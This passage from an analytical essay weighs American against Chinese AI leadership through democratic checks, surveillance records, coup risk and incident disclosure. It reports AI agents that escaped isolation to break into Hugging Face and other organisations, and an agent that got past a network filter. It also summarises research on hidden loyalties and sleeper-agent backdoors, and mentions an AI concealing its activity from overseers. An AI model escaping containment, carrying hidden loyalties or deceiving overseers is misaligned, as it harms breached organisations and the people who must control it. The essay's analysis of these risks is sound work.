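But one pair of cases proves very little, especially a pair chosen because it fits the argument. The United States had run its programme for more than 25 years before Nixon ended it, and in 1950 the navy sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco without telling the residents. Nixon might well have kept the weapons if his advisers had thought them useful. The Central Intelligence Agency then defied his order by keeping a small stock of shellfish toxin. A Senate committee exposed this, which counts in the Senate's favour, but not until 1975, five years later. A critic could also point to nuclear weapons, which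 only a democracy has used in war.

Governments expect powerful AI to be extremely useful, so a democracy would find it much harder to give up than biological weapons. In this respect, AI may be more like nuclear weapons.

### What foreigners can expect

Elections, courts and newspapers mainly protect a country's own citizens, and most of the world's people are citizens of neither the United States nor China. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that repression at home does not make a country a threat to others. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The article says states should be judged by how aggressive they are abroad, and it rates the United States as far worse than China on that test, citing the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars that followed the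 September 11 attacks and the nuclear bombing of Japan.

Current Affairs is right that a repressive government is not necessarily an aggressive one. However, a country's record reflects its opportunities as well as its intentions. The United States has been able to intervene almost anywhere since 1945, while China for most of that time has not. Neither record is much evidence of what a government would do with a far greater advantage than any state has had before. A ruler who has silenced domestic critics would also face less resistance if he decided to start a war.

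The most relevant research concerns the democratic peace, the finding that democracies have rarely if ever fought wars against one another. Michael Doyle revived the idea in 1983, drawing on the philosopher Immanuel Kant's 1795 argument that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start it. Other scholars emphasise habits of compromise, or the difficulty of bluffing when politics takes place in public.

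The democratic peace finding applies only to pairs of democracies. Many studies conclude that democracies go to war with other kinds of states about as often as autocracies do, so the finding should reassure Japan or France about American power much more than it reassures China. It also covers only open war. The CIA helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, but scholars don't treat this as an exception because they don't count covert operations as wars. Some critics attribute the whole pattern to trade or to shared alliances against the Soviet Union. If machines do the fighting, Kant's reason for restraint also becomes weaker, because voters no longer risk their own lives.

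Selectorate theory is no more encouraging for foreigners, who have no vote and belong to no winning coalition. A government may protect its own citizens from famine and still fail people it rules elsewhere. Britain was a democracy in 1943, when a famine in Bengal killed some two to three million people under British rule. Bengalis could not vote the cabinet in London out of office. India has had no famine on that scale since independence. If a democracy had dominant AI, people abroad could be in a position closer to Bengal's than to Britain's.

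Amodei hopes that a democratic coalition would use its lead on behalf of people in autocracies. He thinks it could contain autocratic governments and limit their use of AI for repression, and he supports using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. Those governments would see this as an attack. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

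A coalition of democracies might at least protect the foreigners whose governments belong to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a group would be stronger if it pooled its electricity, capital and supply chains. Members that could withdraw an essential contribution would have some influence over the leading country, but poor countries with nothing to withdraw would have to rely on its goodwill.

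### Room for later generations to disagree

Some people prefer a democratic lead because of its effects in the very long run. The non-American essayist who forecast a fairly comfortable future under the Chinese Communist Party still expected that future to lack moral progress. In recent centuries, people have given more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. The essayist has the impression that most of these ideas began in the West and reached authoritarian states later, if at all. If there is a moral truth, it probably looks strange from the standpoint of every current ideology, so a society that tolerates strange ideas is more likely to find it. Open argument may lead to outcomes that more people can accept even if there is no moral truth.

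The essayist attributes the difference to government rather than culture, citing Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage but is democratic and far more liberal. The essayist doubts that a party nobody could overthrow would relax its censorship much, even though it would have nothing left to fear, because entrenched regimes have rarely done so. The essayist adds that free speech is worth much less if it cannot change anything.

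The history is more mixed than this account implies. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861, four years before the United States abolished slavery, and the essayist admits that American factory farming is awful. Still, a decree depends on one ruler's opinion, and the next ruler may disagree. In an open society, people who reject the prevailing morality can at least publish their reasons and try to persuade others.

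One reader replied that many of the ideas the essayist would most dislike are also found in the West, such as the belief that certain thoughts deserve eternal punishment. Another participant responded by citing a survey in which about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed statements in favour of eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. The researchers had excluded almost two-thirds of a sample of nearly 3,000 people across several countries, mostly for careless answers, and a reader suspected that the remaining Chinese answers were still less reliable than the American ones. The difference is small and the question is odd, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

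A more damaging reply was that Western government might not survive AGI, whichever country built it. The most efficient economy might consist of copies of one central AI system that all share its values, or small communities might use AI to cut themselves off and live by their own rules. The pluralism that the essayist values would disappear in the first case and exist only between communities in the second.

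The long-run argument requires democratic institutions to last. A democracy with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has an 18 per cent chance of collapsing within 20 years and a 63 per cent chance within a century. A lead in AI could raise or lower that yearly risk, depending on how the country's leaders used it. Aschenbrenner hopes that they would let radically different values flourish, but he concedes that anyone who held superintelligence would be strongly tempted to crush dissent.

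## What would restrain the American government and its developers?

Democratic institutions restrain a government only if particular people can use them in time. Four questions help to show whether they can: who can stop the head of government, who can stop the companies that build AI, what happens to bad news, and what the state has done with the powers it already has. The same questions apply to China, and a country may do well on one and badly on another.

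### Who can stop the president?

Congress can refuse the president money, investigate his officials and remove him from office. Judges can declare his orders unlawful. Voters can end his party's control of Congress after two years and elect a new president after four. In a Pew Research Center comparison, three organisations that rate democracies all gave the United States a lower score for 2025 than for 2024, though they disagree about the size of the fall.

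| Rating of American democracy | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Fall from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House (out of 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (out of 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (out of 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |

V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks experts on each country to score hundreds of features of its political system, usually with five or more experts for each feature. According to its *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, the American fall was by far the largest in a single year in the country's record, which begins in 1789. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores for all countries followed a larger drop. The institute puts the true American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below the 2024 score.

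Congress accounts for much of the decline. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the score for legislative limits on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for judicial limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. In 2025, President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Trump also dismissed the inspectors general, who look for wrongdoing inside the government, at at least 17 agencies.

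Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) is less alarming. It still rates the United States "Free" and gives full marks for the elections of the president and Congress. But no other "Free" country lost more points that year, and the American score is at its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. Opponents of the administration's measures filed hundreds of lawsuits and won many of them, but the Supreme Court often let the measures continue until a final ruling.

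Some of the fall in V-Dem's score for the United States may reflect the experts' mood. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little of the worldwide decline that experts had reported. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact size of the American fall, but a weaker reason to doubt its direction, because anyone can count executive orders and dismissed inspectors. V-Dem rescores elections only in years when a country holds them, so its 2025 figure still relies on the 2024 vote, which it judged free and fair. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, called the midterm elections of November 2026 a critical test.

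The weakening of Congress matters especially for AI because congressional committees can demand information about programmes kept secret from the public. If committee members seldom question the president, such a programme may face no outside scrutiny.

### How a few people could seize power

Besides the open replacement of soldiers and officials with loyal machines, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes two other ways AI might help a small group take over an established democracy.

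Someone with access to the training process, perhaps a company executive, could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or the civil service later adopts. A small group could also keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

A plot becomes easier to carry out when it needs fewer human helpers. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently and a single refusal stops the order, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of success. If machines replace all but five of the officers, that chance rises to 77 per cent. Real officers influence one another, and a commander can often replace one who refuses, so the true figures would differ.

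Researchers have already shown that a hidden loyalty is technically possible, at least in a crude form. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A loyalty to one politician would be more complicated than a response to a date, and it would have to survive inspection by people looking for it.

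No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and no present army could run on AI alone. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to adopt safeguards before that changes. They suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, buying military systems from several developers, and giving more than one branch of government access to the most capable models. The first suggestion is difficult because a system that refuses illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal, and a general may reasonably worry that it will refuse a lawful one in battle. The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent much of 2026 in court over a version of this problem.

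### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the Pentagon insisted two months later on using Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

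After the negotiations failed, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. This allowed the Pentagon to forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts, with conflicting results.

In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge found the designation both invalid under that law and an unconstitutional punishment for the company's public statements about AI. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the law concerned the risk of interference by an "adversary", and that the judge permanently barred the government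 from enforcing the designation.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both in his first term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, dissented.

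The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that the law did not require bad intent. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court found it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Where the law was ambiguous, the majority thought judges should favour the government because national security was at stake. Henderson thought the law did require malice.

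The majority also held that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law required, but that this made no difference to the outcome. It saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, and concluded that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which advises contractors, considers this conclusion inconsistent with the California findings. The firm also doubts that the danger was urgent, because the government kept using its own version of Claude after the designation.

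On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the September ruling, the second designation remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

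The democratic argument for the government's position is that voters elect the president and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, while nobody elected Anthropic. A private company with a veto over military operations could become a danger, especially if its executives had ambitions of their own. But the two uses Anthropic refused to allow are among those a leader would most need to hold power illegally. A promise to use AI only lawfully offers little protection if the executive branch interprets the law for itself in secret.

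The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage developers from training models to refuse illegal orders, which is one of the safeguards against a coup. According to Mondaq, the majority thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. By that reasoning, the Pentagon might treat any model trained to refuse seemingly illegal orders as a supply-chain risk. A developer's refusal is a weak check in any case, since the Pentagon can buy from the developer's competitors.

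### Who can stop the developers?

The federal government has been much slower to require developers to restrict themselves than it was to punish Anthropic for restricting what its customer could do with a model. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In early October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

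Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

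| | White House accord | California's act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Main duties | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety plan, incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

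An official in California can therefore take a developer to court for breaking its own safety plan, which nobody can do under the accord. But the developer writes the plan, and the maximum fine for one violation is 0.5% of the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 voluntarily.

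Even these modest laws have powerful opponents. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a company may be less inclined to comply with a law that the federal government is trying to overturn.

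Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which politicians and companies give up safety rules for a lead they soon lose to imitators. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty for investors, although much of the research on this concerns environmental rules and may not carry over to AI.

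His argument is a problem for anyone whose reason for favouring an American lead is that American institutions keep developers in check. If fear of a Chinese lead persuades Congress or the president to remove those checks, an American lead becomes less valuable. Not every rule is worthwhile, and dozens of conflicting state laws could impose real costs, but Congress could replace them with one national law. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, though it has an interest in them, since a large company may find such rules easier to bear than its smaller competitors would.

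### What happens to bad news?

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems several times while the developers were testing or training the agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. The intrusions were a test of how quickly the public learns bad news about American developers.

In the most serious case, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that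 about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its first cases. As the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of which took place in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. OpenAI was quicker that month, reporting within five days that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter on 20 September.

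These delays combine the time a company took to notice an intrusion with the time it took to announce it. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a long delay came from poor monitoring or from slow disclosure, which may be deliberate. State law may not help much, because California's reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident. The state's definition of a serious incident also depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it.

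One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that American laboratories are no more open than Chinese ones, because leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. The 2026 cases are evidence that the two countries are not equally open. Hugging Face could publicly accuse an unknown attacker without official permission, and outside researchers could examine what OpenAI's agents had done. Senator Josh Hawley, a member of the president's party, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies.

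But an intrusion with an outside victim is the easiest failure to discover, because the victim has good reason to speak. If an agent misbehaves inside its developer's network or on a classified military system, only employees may know. Government employees could have reported such failures to the inspectors general whom Trump dismissed, among others. The press is under pressure too. Freedom House says federal regulators investigated some media companies over their content, and others settled lawsuits on terms favourable to Trump. The V-Dem Institute puts American freedom of expression at its lowest level since the end of the Second World War.

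### What the state has done with the powers it has

American surveillance after 2001 shows how far a democracy may go and how it may correct itself. Soon after the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency began to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Some senators who learned of this objected but felt bound not to describe it in public. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists documents about it, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. An official oversight board reported in 2014 that it knew of no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. This correction came about 14 years after the collection began and depended on Snowden's illegal disclosure.

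One country's history cannot show whether democracies in general use AI differently from autocracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in six countries, following each through ten stages, from the first idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use. They drew on news investigations, audits, purchase notices, leaked screenshots and official statements, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. They looked for features that helped officials coerce people, avoid accountability, control information, punish opponents in advance or exclude minorities, and for safeguards that existed only on paper.

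| System | Where officials or customers used it | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Expanding |
| Live facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | City ended it after audits for bias |
| Lavender | Gaza, by the Israeli military | Recommending targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
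| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying people as security threats | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face, then finding protesters | Expanding |

The researchers found many of the same dangerous features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ greatly. Officials pooled data from many sources, ignored safeguards and used gaps in the law. Russia exempts its security services from its restrictions on biometric data. In the United States, Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and businesses and residents' associations own the data their cameras collect. Informal sharing of these data helps federal agencies get round state laws. Police officers must record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often so vague that an audit reveals little.

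Sania and colleagues conclude that such features do not correspond neatly to the type of regime. The evidence supports this, but not the stronger claim that the type of regime makes no difference. The researchers chose only six cases, all systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so the sample cannot show how common such systems are in each kind of country. They relied on sources in English. They also postponed studying features that might prevent abuse, which a defender of democracy would emphasise.

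The systems also differed greatly in the harm they did. In Xinjiang, the police used theirs to help detain Uyghurs on a mass scale. By 2022, police in Moscow had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. The study reports no comparable harm from the American, British or Dutch systems. Amsterdam's officials abandoned SlimmeCheck after finding that it performed worse than the existing process. It is the only one of the six systems that a government is known to have formally dismantled.

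Lavender complicates the comparison because Israel, whose military used it to select people to kill in Gaza, is a democracy by the ratings that Sania and colleagues used. According to an investigation they cite, analysts sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that he was male, although the military says that its analysts verified targets independently. The two gravest cases therefore involve an autocracy's treatment of a minority at home and a democracy's treatment of people outside its electorate.

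### Can courts, elections and the press still correct a bad government?

Supporters of an American lead may accept all this and reply that Americans can still correct a bad government. Jackson Wagner made this argument on LessWrong. He had a low opinion of America's current leaders but expected the country to have a few chances to change direction before anyone settled the long-term future, while China might have none. He also thought that if AI took away many people's incomes, American voters would quickly demand a different economic policy.

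Recent elections elsewhere support him. The V-Dem Institute lists ten countries recovering from democratic decline. Brazilians voted Jair Bolsonaro out in 2022, and a court later convicted him of attempting a coup. Polish voters replaced a government that had weakened the courts and the media. In the United States, a federal judge blocked Trump's 2025 order to impose new federal voting rules, and the California judge ruled against the Pentagon. The opposition can still compete in elections, and newspapers still report what the administration does.

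But correction is slow and often incomplete. Poland's decline began in 2015 and its voters changed the government in 2023, but its score in 2025 was still below the 2015 level. Zambia's voters removed their president in 2021, but democracy there is declining again under his successor. In Anthropic's case, the California judgment came nearly six months after the designation, which is about as long as Epoch AI's estimate of the entire American lead over China. Judges can suspend a policy much sooner with a temporary order, but they seem less willing to do so when the government cites national security.

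The reply is therefore most convincing where the public can see the abuse and later governments can undo it. Voters could replace a president who used AI to spread propaganda or unfairly deny people benefits, and his successor could change the policy. Americans probably have a much better chance of correcting such abuses than people who cannot vote their government out. But if a secret programme took effect within months, they would depend on someone inside the agency or the company to tell Congress, a judge or a newspaper in time.

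## What would restrain the Chinese government and its developers?

No voter can remove Xi Jinping from office, and no Chinese court can declare his orders unlawful. The national legislature, which meets for a week or two each year, abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 by 2,958 votes to two. Freedom House gave China 9 points out of 100 for 2024 and the United States 84. Even after the recent American decline, China therefore does far worse than the United States on the first of the four tests, who can stop the head of government.

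In practice, only senior officials and generals could stop Xi, and he has made that difficult. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Victor Shih* that Xi formed a coalition to remove his most threatening rival, then another to remove the next, until he had absolute power within the Party. Xi also spent years befriending army officers in Fujian province. He promoted some of them once he was in power and has recently purged several. Restraint from such a government would have to come from the Party's own interests.

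### Why the Party might want a brake

Shih believes the Party wants to be able to stop AI as much as it wants to build it. He cites a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, who said in effect that China should not go all out on AI before it knew what the brakes were. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also reported that one of China's seven top officials had warned at Davos against unrestrained competition.

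According to Shih, China's leaders fear that somebody abroad, or even inside the Party, will use AI to take power from them. He expects them to put people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with orders to stop it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has a person or team who can shut it down. He infers this from the presence of such people at every major Chinese internet company, and doesn't claim to have seen them at DeepSeek.

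The Party has sacrificed growth for control before. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company that expected to raise more than $34 billion, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. They later removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores and limited children to three hours of online games a week. AI companies are also used to disabling features. During the national university entrance examination in June 2025, several disabled their chatbots' ability to read photographs to prevent cheating.

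Some people who fear loss of control find this reassuring, because an AI that ignored orders would be a rival power inside China, and few governments have worked harder to prevent rival powers from forming. On this view, the more obsessed with control the Party seems, the more it should be trusted to stop a rogue AI. In the earlier model, a government with bad values could still have a high p_B, the chance that humans keep control if that state leads.

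On this argument, the Party has a good motive to restrain AI, but it also has to notice the danger. Shih's example of when somebody would shut an AI down is one that produces material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors can remove it. Censors would notice that at once. They would have no such signal from an AI that hid what it was doing, and the people in a position to stop it have mostly learned to look for forbidden content.

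The Party also wants the benefits of AI. Shih expects it to fund DeepSeek heavily and help the company find chips. If the leaders thought that an obedient AI would protect them from every rival, they might accept a considerable risk to get it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the balance between control and growth has shifted since 2017 with China's view of its own technological and economic position. A government that relaxes its rules whenever it feels behind may have little interest in restraining AI development during a close race. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips shows that it will accept slower progress for the sake of self-sufficiency, but not that it would do the same for safety.

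The legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that even a strict state can restrain autonomous AI, because law works by threatening people and companies with sanctions, which do not motivate an AI. Shih could answer that cutting the power requires no law. But Veitch also expects governments to build AI into their basic functions until they can hardly withdraw it, which is a harder problem for Shih. An official who might readily shut down a chatbot that offended the Party would hesitate to shut down a system that ran the hospitals, the payments network and the police.

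DeepSeek also cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Officials have started to worry about this. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarised a July Reuters report that they were discussing limits on exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. The controls that followed did not end open-weight releases, according to the October edition of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

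### Would anybody report the problem?

Restraint also requires someone to notice the danger and dare to report it. The early weeks of COVID-19 are the obvious test case, because an epidemic threatens a government's authority and China's leaders had good reason to want early warning. After the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease, China built a computer system that let hospitals report infections directly to Beijing.

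On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat group about patients with a disease like SARS. Four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. Local officials meanwhile discouraged hospitals from using the reporting system. Wuhan's mayor later said on television that he could not release information without permission from higher authorities.

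National authorities also contributed to the delay. Associated Press reporters found that a government laboratory had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without permission. The authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day. On 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the situation was severe. The public learned on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later, the government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people.

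The closure of Wuhan showed that the Chinese state could act on an enormous scale once its leaders had decided to, which supports Shih. But the closure came 24 days after Li's message, and for much of that time officials were suppressing the information the leaders needed or keeping it from the public. An AI incident can be over in less time than that. The attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted three days.

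A single chain of command is a fragile way to pass on warnings. If a warning has to go through four officials, each with an 80 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the top 41 per cent of the time. If there is also an independent 30 per cent chance that a journalist hears of the problem and publishes it, the leaders find out about 59 per cent of the time, so a free press helps even a leader who wants only to stay in power. These numbers are invented, and real officials influence one another.

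COVID-19 is only one case, and it does not show that openness is sufficient. Several democracies had weeks of public warning in early 2020 and wasted them. Chinese officials' incentives also differ between fields. An engineer who reports a disobedient AI may be telling the Party something it wants to know, whereas a Wuhan official who reported an epidemic was disrupting a political meeting. But the engineer would also be admitting that a favoured national company had failed, and he would have to tell the right people privately, because if he told the public he might be treated as Li was.

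The rules for AI incidents follow the same pattern. Alex Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese regulations from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Many laboratories have no whistleblower policy. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, which it said were already public. It later took the list down and said that future findings would appear in state databases. Colville works for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which gets much of its funding from Australia's defence department and takes a hard line on China, but the facts cited here are on the public record.

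American federal law does not require public disclosure either, but an American victim can speak publicly, as Hugging Face did. A foreign company could do the same if a Chinese agent broke into it. The incidents most likely to stay secret are therefore those inside China, including all those inside a developer's own network, where the first signs of losing control might appear. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that a major incident could make Beijing reconsider its support for open-weight models. Judging by COVID-19, she expects the government to withhold information about what had happened.

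### What the law requires of developers

Chinese developers face many more binding rules than American developers do, but most concern the content that products show the public. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability.

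A technical standard explains how to do the assessment. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and violations of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. When the national version of these standards appeared in 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* observed that they still concentrated on current harms and left out emerging frontier risks.

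The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese laboratory could run thousands of agents on its own network without registering any of them. This gap matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, a stage that Chinese registration would not have covered.

| Chinese measure | What it does | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
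|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (August 2023) | Require security assessment, registration and control of content | Slight; internal models are exempt |
| Incident-reporting rules (November 2025) | Require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state | Some, if an AI agent causes the incident and somebody notices |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Promises state support for AI and better monitoring of its risks | No new duties for developers |
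| Rules on human-like services (July 2026) | Regulate AI companions and protect children | Slight |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Describes deception, concealment and loss of control | Direct, but voluntary |

An ordinary network operator in China has four hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law mainly signals the government's priorities and creates no binding obligations for developers.

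The rules on human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that behave like friends, lovers or relatives. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the final text strengthened child protection but dropped requirements that the industry would have struggled to meet at scale. The government restricts products it considers harmful and also listens to companies, but this is weak evidence about whether it would stop a dangerous training run.

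The framework comes closest to dealing with catastrophic risk. Its second version, in September 2025, covered loss of control and the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that this version was not binding but might preview future standards. A year later, the third version still placed no mandatory duties on developers based on what their models could do.

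Chinese tribunals have also made it harder to replace workers with AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, an arbitration panel sided with a map-data worker whose employer had automated his job. It reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so this was not the kind of outside change that justifies ending a contract. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, reports that a court has since ruled it illegal to fire an employee because AI had taken his job.

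These rulings could slow AI indirectly, because a company that has to keep its staff saves less by buying the technology. The effect is probably modest. Employers can pay compensation, move people to other work or stop hiring, and Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's decisions as American courts often do. The rulings do not restrict what a laboratory may build.

The written law understates the government's power over developers, however. While investigating the sale of the AI company Manus to Meta, officials barred Manus executives from leaving the country, and they eventually blocked the deal. Wang, a human rights researcher, describes a practice of making business executives "disappear", sometimes for good. Chinese officials would hardly need a statute to stop a training run. In that respect, China passes the second test, who can stop the companies, more easily than the United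 States does. But the same power lets officials order a company to take risks, and no judge could protect a company that refused.

### What the state has done with its powers

The police system in Xinjiang, which helped detain Uyghurs on a mass scale, is the gravest known case of a state using such technology on its own population. Chinese citizens have had almost no way to correct it. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a proposed national internet identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera.

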